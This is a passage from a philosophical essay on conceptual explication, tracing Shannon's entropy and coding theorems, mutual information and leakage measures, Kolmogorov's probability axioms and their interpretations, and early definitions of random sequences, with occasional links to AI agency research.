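3. If someone splits a choice into two successive choices, the original H is the weighted sum of the separate values of H.

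Suppose that three outcomes have probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The choice among them can be made in two steps. The first is between the most likely outcome and the other two together, each with probability 1/2. Half the time, a second choice is needed between the other two, whose probabilities are now 2/3 and 1/3. The third condition requires that H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) = H(1/2, 1/2) + ½ H(2/3, 1/3).

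Shannon proved that, apart from the choice of unit, only one formula satisfies all three conditions:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Shannon called this quantity entropy. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. The choice among three outcomes has an entropy of 1 + ½ × 0.918, or about 1.46 bits.

Shannon gave this proof much less weight than Turing gave his analysis of the clerk. He described the theorem and its assumptions as "in no way necessary for the present theory", and wrote that the real justification of his definitions would lie in their implications. He was in effect defending an explicatum by its fruitfulness, two years before Carnap published his criteria.

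### What the coding theorems guarantee

The first of those implications concerns compression. Suppose a source emits the letters A, B, C and D independently, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Its entropy is 1.75 bits per letter. A code with two binary digits for every letter wastes some capacity, but Shannon's code, which uses 0, 10, 110 and 111, averages exactly 1.75 digits per letter. A reader can decode a string of these codewords without marks between letters, because no codeword is the beginning of another.

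Shannon's theorem for noiseless channels generalizes the example. If a source has an entropy of H bits per symbol and a channel can carry C bits per second, then suitable codes can transmit at any average rate below C/H symbols per second, and no code can exceed C/H. This is because nearly all long messages of N symbols have a probability close to 2^(−NH). There are only about 2^(NH) such messages, so roughly NH binary digits can number them. The rare remaining messages can have longer codes without much effect on the average code length.

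To measure how much a noisy channel conveys, Shannon subtracted from the information sent the uncertainty about the sent message that remains once the recipient has the received one. In his example, a channel carries 1,000 binary digits per second, with zeros and ones equally likely, and gets one digit in a hundred wrong. The remaining uncertainty is 0.081 bits per digit, so the channel conveys 919 bits per second. Counting only the correct digits would give 990, which is too high because the recipient does not know which digits are wrong. If noise made the received digits entirely independent of the transmitted ones, half would still be right by chance, and counting them would give 500 bits per second for a channel that conveyed nothing.

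Later writers call this difference the mutual information of the sent signal X and the received signal Y:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains when one knows Y, and H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair. Mutual information is symmetric, so X carries as much information about Y as Y does about X. The capacity of a noisy channel is the largest mutual information that any choice of source can achieve.

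Now suppose that the channel flips each digit with probability 0.11. The remaining uncertainty is −(0.11 log₂ 0.11 + 0.89 log₂ 0.89), or almost exactly 0.5 bits, so the capacity is about half a bit per digit. The obvious way to reduce errors is to repeat each digit. If the sender transmits every digit three times and the receiver takes a majority vote, the error rate falls to about 3.4 per cent. Five repetitions reduce it to about 1.1 per cent, but the sender then transmits only one digit of the message for every five digits on the line. Shannon remarked that one would expect the transmission rate to approach zero as the error rate does, but that this "is by no means true".

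Under Shannon's theorem for noisy channels, a source that produces information more slowly than the channel's capacity can be encoded so that errors are as rare as one likes. If the source is faster than the capacity, every code leaves the recipient with uncertainty at least as large as the excess. A suitable code can therefore send 0.4 bits per digit almost without error on the channel with 11 per cent errors, although repetition at that rate leaves many more errors.

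A rough count shows why. In a block of 1,000 digits the channel flips about 110, which it can do in about 2^500 ways. So for any block that arrives, about 2^500 of the 2^1000 possible blocks could plausibly have been the original. If the sender has picked 2^400 blocks at random to stand for her messages, the chance that a wrong one is among the plausible originals is about 2^400 × 2^500 / 2^1000, or 2^(−100). This chance is smaller still for longer blocks, provided that the rate stays below capacity. Since random codes have a low chance of error on average, at least one code must have a low chance of error.

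The argument proves that a good code exists but doesn't provide a practical one. Pierce observes that random codewords are fine for proving theorems but impractical for sending messages. Such codes also need long blocks, which cause long delays. Engineers can nevertheless use the theorem to determine how much any code they have could still be improved.

The mathematician J. L. Doob wrote in his review of Shannon's paper that "it is not always clear that the author's mathematical intentions are honorable". By Pierce's account, Doob recognized neither the engineering importance of the work nor the new field of mathematics it opened. So even a very fruitful explication may not look fruitful to competent judges when it appears.

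### Did Shannon change the subject?

Entropy often does not match ordinary judgements about information. A machine that prints the digits of π has zero entropy because its output involves no chance, and Shannon noted that nobody needs a channel to "transmit" the digits, because the recipient could compute them. Yet a person who does not know the digits learns something from reading them. A source that types letters at random has a higher entropy than one that produces English, which Shannon estimated to be about half redundant. If a sender is equally likely to report a fire or a delivery of flowers, either report carries one bit.

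In 1963 Peter Strawson made a similar objection to explication in general. He argued that replacing an ordinary concept with a precise scientific one does not help someone who wants a philosophical understanding of the ordinary concept. He compared this to offering a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the human heart. According to Dutilh Novaes and Reck, the underlying worry is that formal tools may not be able to handle philosophical questions completely.

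Carnap replied in the same volume by comparing natural language to a pocketknife, which is useful for many purposes. A specialized instrument is better for some tasks. A microtome, for example, cuts tissue into very thin slices for the microscope. Nobody accuses a bacteriologist who uses a microtome of avoiding the question of how to use a pocketknife correctly.

Carnap's reply succeeds for a purpose that we can state in advance. Shannon wanted to know how fast a channel can carry messages, and the ordinary concept of information could not settle that. The reply does not help explain what it is for a message to inform someone, and Carnap did not need to claim that it did. People go wrong when they report a result about Shannon's measure as a result about the ordinary concept.

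Shannon's case also illustrates the tension between similarity and fruitfulness, which Dutilh Novaes and Reck call the "paradox of adequate formalization". Departing from the informal concept can make a formal one more fruitful, but its results may then be about something else. Dutilh Novaes and Reck still think formalization is worthwhile as a tool for discovery. Shannon could count typical messages and compare the count with what a channel allows because the only property a message has in his theory is its probability. If he had tried to include meaning, there would probably have been no coding theorems.

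A similar omission could matter more for agency. Having a goal means aiming to bring something about, and the difficulty in Soares's diamond example was making a machine's goal refer to diamond in the world. A definition of agency that left out what goals refer to might yield excellent theorems but be of little use to the people who asked for it.

### Attempts to put meaning back

Warren Weaver tried to extend the theory almost at once. In his contribution to *The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon and Weaver 1949), he distinguished the technical problem of how accurately people can transmit symbols, the semantic problem of how precisely the symbols convey the intended meaning, and the effectiveness problem of how well the received meaning influences conduct. He acknowledged that Shannon's theory applies directly only to the technical problem, but argued that it had significance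 for the others. Shannon's examples of text generated from the statistics of English had impressed him, and he hoped that the same mathematics would help with semantics and translation. Pierce reported in 1973 that linguists had since rejected statistical models of language. Engineers have revived them on a very large scale in today's language models, though what these models show about meaning is disputed.

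Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Carnap proposed a theory of semantic information in 1953. They measured the content of a sentence by the total probability of the possible states of the world that it excludes. Suppose that a language can describe only whether it is raining, whether it is cold and whether it is windy, and that the eight combinations are equally probable. "It is raining" excludes four of them and has a content of 1/2. "It is raining and cold" excludes six and has a content of 3/4. "It is raining or it is not raining" excludes none, so its content is 0.

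By the same rule, "It is raining and it is not raining" excludes all eight and has a content of 1, the highest possible. On Bar-Hillel and Carnap's alternative scale, the negative logarithm of a sentence's probability, a contradiction carries infinite information. They accepted this, reasoning that a contradiction asserts too much to be true. But someone who wants to know the weather learns nothing from it. Carnap's own explicatum therefore also departs sharply from ordinary usage, and it has had no success comparable to the coding theorems.

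The philosopher Luciano Floridi avoids the result by defining semantic information as well-formed, meaningful and truthful data, so contradictions and false reports are not information. Ordinary usage only partly supports him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Information*, most people would accept that anyone who gets the information that something is so knows that it is so, but they would also accept that secret services sometimes distribute false information. No definition can fit both judgements, so an explicator has to give one up.

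Definitions of information have not converged as definitions of computability did. Shannon's uses probability, Floridi's uses truth, and Kolmogorov's uses the length of computer programs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy judges that the three have "next to nothing in common" and that some of them conflict, though it sees better prospects than before for unifying the quantitative measures, which share a mathematical framework. The definitions lack a single explicandum because Shannon, Floridi and Kolmogorov started from different parts of the ordinary notion.

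Many people nonetheless borrowed Shannon's vocabulary for other problems. In "The Bandwagon", a 1956 editorial, he warned that information theory's reputation had perhaps outgrown its actual accomplishments. He thought some of its ideas would prove useful in fields such as psychology and economics, but only after slow work with hypotheses and experiments, because applying the same words to a new subject establishes nothing. Pierce judged the early literature more harshly, saying that most papers published on information theory up to 1950 were irrelevant to Shannon's work.

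The dispute continues in physics, where thermodynamic entropy has the same mathematical form as Shannon's. Norton (2026), in *Claims that information is fundamental are mistaken*, argues that the resemblance is superficial. For a molecule moving about a chamber, the probabilities reflect how often it occupies each state. For a molecule trapped on one side of a partition to store a 0 or a 1, they express ignorance about which side it is on, and the device works only if the molecule stays on that side. Followers of Rolf Landauer disagree because they hold that erasing a bit necessarily dissipates heat. The formula alone can't settle the matter, just as Peano's axioms alone could not determine what "5" means.

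### Mutual information as a True Name

Wentworth's radio example does not depend on meaning, so Strawson's objection hardly applies to it. If the designer ensured only that the stray signal had zero correlation with the device's internal signals, an eavesdropper might still learn something about the internal signals with more elaborate statistics, a possibility that zero mutual information rules out.

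Two variables can have zero correlation and still share information. Suppose an internal signal X takes the values −1, 0 and 1 with equal probability, and the radio signal Y is the square of X. The correlation between X and Y is exactly zero because the positive and negative values of X cancel. But Y is 0 when X is 0 and 1 otherwise, so anyone who receives Y knows whether X is 0. Since X determines Y, their mutual information equals the entropy of Y. Y is 0 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3, so its entropy is 0.918 bits, out of the 1.585 bits needed to specify X.

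Correlation fails here because it measures only linear relationships. Mutual information is zero exactly when the signals X and Y are statistically independent, which means that receiving Y does not change the probability of any value of X. Anything an eavesdropper computes from Y alone is then also independent of X, whatever method or amount of computing power they use. Wentworth is therefore right that a formula can withstand at least one kind of unlimited optimization.

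However, the radio example supports less than it may seem to, because it relies only on independence, a concept mathematicians had long before Shannon. Shannon added a scale for signals that are *not* independent. The example shows that zero on this scale means what the designer hopes, but not whether the other values do.

Even when the mutual information is exactly zero, the secret is protected only against the eavesdropper that the designer modelled. Wentworth claims only that nobody can learn the internal signals "via leaked radio". Suppose that the device disguises each secret bit by flipping it whenever a random bit is 1. If the radio leaks the random bit and the power cable leaks the disguised one, each signal alone has zero mutual information with the secret, but someone who records both can recover it. To exclude this, the designer must show that everything an eavesdropper could observe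 is *jointly* independent of the secret, and no theorem can supply the list of what he could observe. She also needs the right probabilities. If the device behaves differently when it overheats, a proof based on its normal behaviour doesn't cover overheating.

Work on proxies suggests that optimizing a proxy tends to widen such gaps. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* discusses a theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell about a measure that depends on only some of the features people care about. When resources are limited and improving any feature uses some of them, maximizing the measure eventually drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible value. Neth points out that this need not make things worse overall, because the lowest value may not be very low. But a designer who judged her device only by its radio leakage could expect to end up with an unshielded power cable.

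### When the leak is not zero

Real devices usually leak a little, and then the amount of mutual information matters. Geoffrey Smith showed in "On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow" (2009) that this amount can be a poor guide to the danger. He compares two programs, here applied to a secret 64-bit number whose possible values are all equally likely. One prints the whole secret if it is a multiple of 8 and prints 1 otherwise, and its output has about 8.17 bits of mutual information with the secret. The other always prints the last 9 bits, and so leaks 9 bits.

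By Shannon's measure, the program that prints multiples of 8 is slightly safer than the one that prints the last 9 bits. Yet an attacker who sees the first program's output has a one in eight chance of learning the entire secret. An attacker who sees the last 9 bits still has to guess the other 55, and the chance of guessing them in one attempt is one in 2^55, or about one in 36 quadrillion.

Smith proposed measuring leakage by how much the output raises the attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try, on a logarithmic scale. By that measure the program that prints multiples of 8 leaks about 61 bits, and the other still leaks 9. Smith didn't find an error in Shannon's mathematics, since the coding theorems explain why entropy, an average, is the right quantity for someone sending long messages over a channel. But an attacker who wants one password cares about his best single guess.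 A measure of goal-directedness that averages over situations could mislead in the same way, since a system that slightly favours a goal everywhere might get the same score as one that almost always ignores the goal but on rare occasions pursues it ruthlessly.

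## Probability: Kolmogorov's axioms and the dispute over what probability is

In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked for the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. He gave three answers, 1/3, 1/2 and 1/4, each by an argument that looks sound. Soares had such paradoxes in mind when he called probability a particularly good analogy for MIRI's research. In 1933 Kolmogorov published the axioms that mathematicians now use as the foundation of probability theory. The axioms settle how probabilities relate to one another, but people still disagree about what a probability is.

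### Three ways to draw a chord

Let the circle have radius 1. Each side of the triangle is then 1/2 from the centre, so a chord is longer than a side exactly when it passes within 1/2 of the centre. Bertrand chooses the chord differently in each of his arguments.

1. By its angle. Fix one end of the chord, which makes no difference by symmetry, and put a corner of the triangle there. The chord can leave this point in any direction within 180 degrees. The two sides that meet at the corner divide the 180 degrees into three equal parts, and the chord is longer than a side only if it falls in the middle part. The probability is 1/3.
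2. By its distance from the centre. Fix the chord's direction, which again makes no difference, and let the chord cross the radius perpendicular to it at a random point. Half of that radius lies within 1/2 of the centre, so the probability is 1/2.
3. By its midpoint. Pick a random point inside the circle and draw the chord that has it as its midpoint. A circle with half the radius has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

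Since the early eighteenth century, mathematicians had defined the probability of an event as the number of equally likely cases that favour it, divided by the total number of equally likely cases. To decide which cases were equally likely, they often relied on what John Maynard Keynes later named the principle of indifference, which treats cases as equally likely when there is no reason to prefer one. This works for dice, because everyone agrees on what the cases are. But Bertrand's problem involves infinitely many chords, and a method that spreads them evenly over angles does not spread them evenly over distances. *Thou shalt not say "at random" in vain* (2018) traces the paradox to the habit of reading "at random" as "uniformly distributed" without saying which quantity is uniform. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) proves that the principle of indifference is consistent with any answer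 from 0 to 1, not just Bertrand's three.

### What Kolmogorov had to work with

The sixth of the open problems that David Hilbert presented in Paris in 1900 was to axiomatize the mathematical parts of physics, as in geometry, beginning with probability and mechanics. Early attempts were unconvincing. Ugo Broggi, who wrote his 1907 dissertation under Hilbert, thought that if probabilities add up for two events that exclude each other, they must also add up for infinitely many. The second claim does not follow from the first, and whether to accept it as an axiom is still controversial.

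The missing tool was measure theory, a general theory of size. In the 1890s Émile Borel extended the idea of length from intervals to more complicated sets of numbers by combining intervals in infinite sequences. Henri Lebesgue built a new theory of integration on this work, and in 1915 Maurice Fréchet pointed out that much of the reasoning does not need geometry. One can assign sizes to the subsets of any set, even a set of functions, as long as the sizes add up properly.

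The binary digits of a number between 0 and 1 can record an endless series of coin tosses, with 1 for heads. The numbers whose series begins with heads fill half of the interval, and those whose series begins with two heads fill a quarter. These lengths equal the probabilities of those results for a fair coin. In 1923 Hugo Steinhaus showed that the theory of endless coin tossing and the theory of length on the interval have the same structure.

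Evgeny Slutsky, a Russian statistician, had proposed a year earlier that a purely mathematical theory should drop the word "probability". The theory would assign numbers called "valences" to cases and add them when the cases are combined. Probability would be one interpretation of these numbers among several. Kolmogorov kept the abstract theory but called its numbers probabilities. Shafer and Vovk call this a bold rhetorical move in *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2003).

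### The axioms

Kolmogorov's *Grundbegriffe der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung* (Foundations of the Theory of Probability) is only 62 pages long. He starts with a set E of possible outcomes and a collection F of subsets of E, which are the events. For one throw of a die, E contains the six faces, and the event "even" is the subset {2, 4, 6}. There are six axioms:

1. If A and B are events, so are "A or B", "A and B" and "A but not B".
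2. E is an event.
3. Every event A has a number P(A) ≥ 0, its probability.
4. P(E) = 1.
5. If A and B have no outcome in common, then P(A ∪ B) = P(A) + P(B).
6. If A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ A₃ ⊇ … is a shrinking sequence of events and no outcome belongs to all of them, then P(Aₙ) approaches 0.

The sixth axiom matters only if there are infinitely many events. Given the other five, it is equivalent to *countable additivity*, the rule that P(A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ …) = P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … for any infinite sequence of events, no two of which overlap. Kolmogorov then defined the conditional probability of B given A as P(B|A) = P(A ∩ B)/P(A), if P(A) is not 0.

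To apply the axioms to Bertrand's problem, one must first specify the probability function P. Consider the event that a chord of a unit circle passes within a distance r of the centre. Its probability is r if one chooses chords by distance, r² if by midpoint, and (2/π) arcsin r if by angle. At r = 1/2 these formulas give 1/2, 1/4 and 1/3. They belong to three different functions P, all of which satisfy the axioms, just as those for a fair die and any loaded die do. Bertrand's answers do not contradict one another, because he did not specify which P he meant.

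The axioms do not determine which P fits an actual drawn chord. The physicist Edwin Jaynes thought that the wording of the problem does. Bertrand did not specify the circle's size or position, so Jaynes argued that the answer must stay the same if either changes, and he arrived at 1/2. Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, replies that applying this requirement still depends on how one selects the chord. *Solving the Hard Problem of Bertrand's Paradox* (2014) defends the principle of indifference, but only for an unambiguous problem and at the point where the randomness enters. On both accounts, someone has to describe a procedure for drawing chords, and that description is not part of mathematics.

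The mathematicians of 1900 were also less confused than Soares's account suggests. Shafer and Vovk warn against seeing the axioms as a "sudden brilliant triumph over confusion and chaos". Poincaré and Borel had already explained other paradoxes of Bertrand's by carefully applying the classical rules, and similar puzzles are still common. Kolmogorov wrote in his preface that specialists had for some time been constructing probability theory along these lines, and that only a complete and uncluttered presentation was missing.

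### What the axioms made possible

Some of the best results now stated in Kolmogorov's framework predate it. In 1909 Borel published the strong law of large numbers, which implies that the proportion of heads in an endless series of fair tosses approaches one half with probability 1. His proof was imperfect, but others soon supplied rigorous ones. In the early 1920s Norbert Wiener gave an exact account of Brownian motion, the erratic movement of pollen grains in water. He showed that a particle's path is continuous with probability 1, and that the probability that it has a definite direction and speed at every moment is 0. Kolmogorov had proved a definitive version of the strong law by 1930.

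Kolmogorov's most original contribution in the book was a general theory of conditional probability. Consider the probability of rain given the exact reading of a thermometer. Every exact reading has probability 0, so the ratio P(A ∩ B)/P(A) becomes 0/0. Kolmogorov instead used a rule that assigns a probability of rain to every possible reading. For any set of readings with positive probability, the average of the rule's values over that set must equal the ordinary conditional probability of rain given that set. A theorem that Otton Nikodym proved in 1930 guarantees that such a rule exists and that any two such rules disagree only on readings whose total probability is 0. *Conditional expectation* extends the idea from the probability of an event to the average value of a quantity.

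At first, mathematicians did not know what to do with this theory. At a colloquium in Geneva in 1937, even Kolmogorov's admirers did not mention it. Joseph Doob finally put it to use in *Stochastic Processes* (1953), which treats quantities that vary randomly over time. Doob made extensive use of martingales, which model a fair game in which a player's expected fortune after the next round equals her present fortune, whatever has happened so far.

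Soares lists what AI researchers would lack without probability theory, including Bayesian networks, the assumption that data points are independent and identically distributed, and proofs that an algorithm eventually finds the best policy. The first two can be stated for finitely many outcomes, for which the rules Abraham De Moivre derived in 1718 are nearly sufficient. Proofs about what happens eventually concern infinite sequences, where the sixth axiom matters. The axioms were certainly fruitful, but Soares's examples also draw a good deal on the two centuries of work that preceded the axioms.

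### Objections to the axioms

Kolmogorov defended the sixth axiom only by its usefulness, or in Carnap's terms, its fruitfulness. He wrote that we adopt it "arbitrarily", since any random process we can observe has only finitely many events, and that researchers had so far found it expedient.

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti rejected the sixth axiom, and with it countable additivity, and accepted only the addition rule for finitely many events. Imagine a lottery with one ticket for every positive whole number, all equally likely to win. If each ticket had a positive probability, the probabilities would add up to more than 1. Each ticket must therefore have probability 0, but by countable additivity the probability that any ticket wins is then also 0, when it should be 1. So the sixth axiom rules out a fair lottery of this kind. Anyone who accepts the axiom must also be, say, 99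 per cent sure that the winning number lies below some definite limit, even without evidence for such a limit. De Finetti saw no reason why a rational person must think like that.

His alternative also has strange consequences. Vovk (2026), in *The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, describes a function P that satisfies the first five axioms and applies to an endless series of trials. An event has probability 0 on each trial, yet with probability 1 it happens on some trial. The waiting time is finite with probability 1, yet for any given number it is longer with probability 1, as with the winning ticket number in de Finetti's lottery. For any fixed number of trials, P gives the same predictions as a model in which the event never happens. Kolmogorov himself remarks in his commentary that an event of probability 0 may well occur in a long enough series. If one treats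 the whole series as a single experiment, as Vovk does, this remark is consistent with the first five axioms but not with the sixth.

Conditional probability raises a separate difficulty. Bertrand also asked how likely it is that two random points on a sphere lie within 10 minutes of arc (a sixth of a degree) of each other. The region that close to the first point covers about 2.1 millionths of the sphere's surface, which suggests a probability of 2.1 millionths. But Bertrand reasoned that one can treat the great circle through both points as known, because all the great circles through the first point are alike. Two of that circle's 2,160 arcs of 10 minutes touch the first point, so the probability seems to be 2/2160, or about 930 millionths.

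Borel explained in 1909 why the second calculation is wrong. A single great circle has no area, so one has to treat it as the limit of a thin bundle of great circles through the first point, like the strip of the Earth between two neighbouring meridians. This strip narrows to nothing at the first point and is widest 90 degrees away, so the second point is more likely to lie about 90 degrees away than close to the first. If one instead approximates the circle by a band of constant width, like a thin belt around the equator, arcs of equal length are equally likely. The phrase "given that the point lies on this circle" therefore has no single meaning. Kolmogorov concluded that one may condition on an event of probability 0 only after specifying the set of alternatives it belongs to, such as all the meridians. The problem is now known as the Borel-Kolmogorov paradox. Bungert and Wacker (2020)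 observe in *The lion in the attic* that without this restriction one can choose almost any conditional probabilities for such an event, and they propose a standard choice based on a general notion of length and area.

Alan Hájek objects to the ratio definition more generally. In "What Conditional Probability Could Not Be" (2003), he points out that the probability that a random point on the Earth lies in the western hemisphere, given that it lies on the equator, is surely 1/2, although the ratio is 0/0. He adds that the probability that a coin lands heads, given that someone tosses it fairly, is 1/2 even if the probability that she will toss it is undefined. He concludes that conditional probability is the basic notion and that the ratio is at best a way to calculate it in favourable cases.

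Kolmogorov's general theory gives an answer in the equator example once one specifies what one would have learned if the point had been elsewhere. It gives none in the coin example, because it always starts from unconditional probabilities. It can also permit clearly unreasonable probabilities, as Paul Lévy showed in 1959. Suppose X is a random number between 0 and 1, and someone learns only which numbers differ from X by a rational number. Kolmogorov's definition allows her to keep treating X as uniformly distributed over the whole interval, which gives probability 0 to the set she has just learned contains X. Lévy rejected the question because no real measurement could have such a result. That seems reasonable, but the axioms do not include this judgement about measurement.

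### Four views of what a probability is

The axioms also leave open what the number P(A) measures. The philosopher Wesley Salmon wanted an interpretation to satisfy the axioms, let people find out the probabilities in principle, and be useful for prediction. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction*, these demands are harder to meet than they look. There are four main candidate interpretations.

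Frequentists say that the probability of an event is how often it happens in a long series of repetitions. Richard von Mises, the most influential frequentist when Kolmogorov wrote, defined it as the limit of the event's frequency in an idealized infinite sequence that he called a collective. This explains the addition rule. If A happens 20 times in 100 trials, B happens 30 times, and they never happen together, then "A or B" happens 50 times. The weakness of the view is that people also want probabilities for events that happen only once. A patient who asks about her own operation belongs to many groups, based on her age, hospital or diagnosis, and the success rate may differ in each.

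Karl Popper proposed that a probability is a *propensity*, the tendency of a physical arrangement to produce a result. This makes sense of single cases, since an atom can have a propensity to decay within the next hour whether or not other atoms exist. But in "Why Propensities Cannot Be Probabilities" (1985), Paul Humphreys argued that propensities violate the rules of conditional probability. Suppose a source emits a photon that has a propensity of 0.8 to hit a half-silvered mirror. If it hits the mirror, it may pass through, and if it misses, it cannot. By the rules of probability, the probability that it hit the mirror, given that it passed through, is 1. But its propensity to hit the mirror should still be 0.8, because what happens later cannot affect it. A defender can reply that conditional probabilities measure propensities only when they give the chance of a later event given an earlier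 one, and that the rest are just results of calculation. The reply is plausible, but it means that not every conditional probability is a propensity.

For de Finetti and Frank Ramsey, a probability is a person's degree of belief, which shows in the bets she considers fair. Their best argument is that this view derives the axioms from something that matters to her, avoiding certain loss. Someone who believes to degree 0.6 both that it will rain and that it won't should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. If she buys both, she pays $1.20 and receives $1 whatever the weather. But a person can avoid certain losses and still hold absurd opinions, for example that a coin which has landed tails a thousand times will almost certainly land heads next.

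Keynes and Carnap accordingly looked for a logical relation. On their view, a probability is the degree to which given evidence supports a hypothesis, so a person can be wrong about it just as she can be wrong about whether an argument is valid. This explains why we think jurors who have heard the same evidence ought to reach similar conclusions. But calculating that degree requires knowing how likely the hypotheses are before any evidence comes in. If we have to use the principle of indifference to set these initial probabilities, Bertrand's problem returns. Carnap devoted most of his last three decades to developing an inductive logic of this kind, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*.

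### Which concept did Kolmogorov make precise?

In his 1945 article Carnap argued that much of this quarrel was futile because "probability" refers to two concepts. *Probability₁* is the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis, and *probability₂* is the relative frequency of something in the long run. Maher illustrates the difference with a coin that you know has either two heads or two tails, though you do not know which. If someone asks for the probability that it will land heads, you can reasonably say 1/2, which describes your evidence. You can also reasonably say that it is either 0 or 1 but that you do not know which, and this describes the coin.

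Carnap's distinction removes the conflict between Keynes and von Mises, since both could be right about different concepts. It does less to resolve the other disputes. Popper and von Mises disagreed about the physical concept, and de Finetti and Keynes disagreed about the concept that concerns evidence and belief, so each concept still has more than one candidate account.

Kolmogorov meant the physical concept. In a two-page section, he connected his axioms to experience by two principles. If one repeats an experiment many times, one can be "practically certain" that the frequency of an event A will be close to P(A). If P(A) is very small, one can be practically certain that A will not happen in a single trial. Kolmogorov's law of large numbers limits how likely the frequency is to be far from P(A). In a million independent trials, the chance that they differ by more than 0.01 is at most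 1/400. If this counts as very small, one can derive the first principle by applying the second to the whole series as a single trial. Vovk thinks that Kolmogorov kept both because the first provides a way to measure probabilities and a motive for the axioms.

Both principles depend on the words "practically certain", which Kolmogorov did not define. These words seem to describe what a person may reasonably expect, so one could object that he explained probability₂ using something like probability₁. In a 1939 letter to Fréchet he conceded that nobody can formally define notions such as a "very large" number of trials, though he thought that only a theory that uses them reflects experience truthfully. He also agreed with Fréchet that axioms need an analysis of their real meaning, which is close to what Carnap said about Peano's axioms for arithmetic. But few took up Kolmogorov's analysis.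 When Ernest Nagel listed nine possible interpretations of the mathematical theory in 1939, he did not discuss Kolmogorov's own.

By Carnap's standard, the six axioms alone do not explicate either concept of probability, because they are also satisfied by things unrelated to chance, such as the share of a field planted with each crop. They become an explication when someone adds an account of what the numbers measure, and different people have added different accounts.

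Kolmogorov's axioms fix the structure of probability without fixing its meaning. If P(A) is 0.3, the probability that A does not happen is 0.7, whether the numbers are frequencies or degrees of belief. A frequentist and a follower of de Finetti can therefore check each other's proofs and use most of the same theorems. But neither can learn from the axioms what the 0.3 refers to or whether it is correct. A theory of agency might succeed in the same way, by establishing how an agent's beliefs, goals and actions must fit together while researchers still disagree about what a goal is. Such a theory would help them work out what a system with a given goal would do, but it would not help them recognize a goal inside a trained machine, which Wentworth wants to do.

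## Randomness: definitions that converge, and some that do not

Here are two possible records of fifty tosses of a fair coin, with 0 for heads and 1 for tails:

01010101010101010101010101010101010101010101010101

00001110011111011110011110010010101111001111010111

Terwijn (2015), in *The Mathematical Foundations of Randomness*, produced the lower record by tossing a coin. Each record has a probability of 1 in 2^50, or about one in 1.1 quadrillion, so under Kolmogorov's axioms they are equally likely. Yet anyone shown the upper record would doubt that it came from a coin. The proportion of tails does not explain the doubt, because it is exactly one half in the upper record and 31 out of 50 in the lower. The axioms do not define what makes an individual outcome random.

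Mathematicians have been proposing definitions of a random sequence since 1919. Some of these definitions converge, as the definitions of computability did, but others do not. Specialists disagree about whether any one definition is uniquely correct.

### Von Mises's collectives

Von Mises based probability on collectives, infinite sequences of trials that meet two conditions. The proportion of each result must approach a limit, and that limit must stay the same in any subsequence chosen without using a trial's result to decide whether to include it. A gambler therefore gains nothing by choosing which tosses in a collective to bet on. The alternating sequence 0101... is not a collective, because every term in an even position is a 1.

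Critics objected that no sequence could meet the second condition. For any sequence, some set of positions contains exactly the positions of the 1s, whether or not anybody knows it. If choosing those positions counts as a way of selecting tosses, every sequence of mixed results fails. Von Mises wanted to admit only reasonable selection rules but never specified which rules were reasonable. In 1937 Abraham Wald proved that collectives exist as long as the admitted rules can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In 1940 Church proposed admitting only the computable rules, in which an algorithm decides from the results so far whether to include the next toss. Computability was first defined in 1936, so von Mises did not have the concept when he proposed his definition.

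Jean Ville had already shown in 1939 that no such repair would be enough. He proved that for any numbered list of selection rules, there is a sequence that satisfies von Mises's conditions for every rule on the list but never has more 0s than 1s at any point. With a fair coin, the lead switches between 0s and 1s infinitely often, with probability 1. Ville's sequence also violates the law of the iterated logarithm, under which each side's lead infinitely often comes close to √(2n ln ln n) after n tosses, or about 2,300 when n is a million.

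Ville's sequence satisfies von Mises's conditions because they concern only limiting proportions. The lead of 1s over 0s can keep growing while its share of the tosses shrinks towards zero; a lead of 1,000 after a million tosses is only 0.1 per cent. A gambler who bets a dollar on 1 at every toss of the sequence is never behind, though her average winnings per toss approach zero.

Other definitions based on frequencies failed more simply. A sequence is *normal* if every block of digits of a given length appears equally often in the long run, a property Borel had studied in 1909. In 1935 Karl Popper suggested that a sequence is random if 0 and 1 follow any given block equally often. Delahaye (1991), in *Le concept de suite aléatoire et la thèse de Church*, notes that Popper's condition is equivalent to normality, although the ideas behind them differ. But in 1933 David Champernowne had found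 that writing the whole numbers one after another makes a normal sequence. In binary this gives 1 10 11 100 101 and so on, so a sequence can meet Popper's condition even though anyone can predict its next digit.

According to Delahaye, Ville no longer believed in 1939 that a satisfactory definition was possible, and Borel, Fréchet and Lévy supported him.

### The shortest program

The next idea came from computing. An alternating sequence of a million digits has a short description ("write 01 half a million times"), but the record of a million coin tosses usually has none much shorter than itself. Between 1960 and 1965, Ray Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently proposed the length of the shortest description as a measure of complexity. Solomonoff was trying to improve on the inductive logic of Carnap, his former teacher.

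The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a universal machine print x and stop. This length depends on the machine, but the *invariance theorem* limits how much.

1. Let U be a universal machine and B any other machine.
2. Write B's table as a string t, in a code that lets U detect where t ends.
3. Let p be the shortest program that makes B print x. Given t followed by p, U reads t, imitates B on p, and prints x.
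4. So K_U(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c, where c is the length of t and does not depend on x.

If B is also universal, the same argument works in the other direction, and the two measures never differ by more than a fixed constant.

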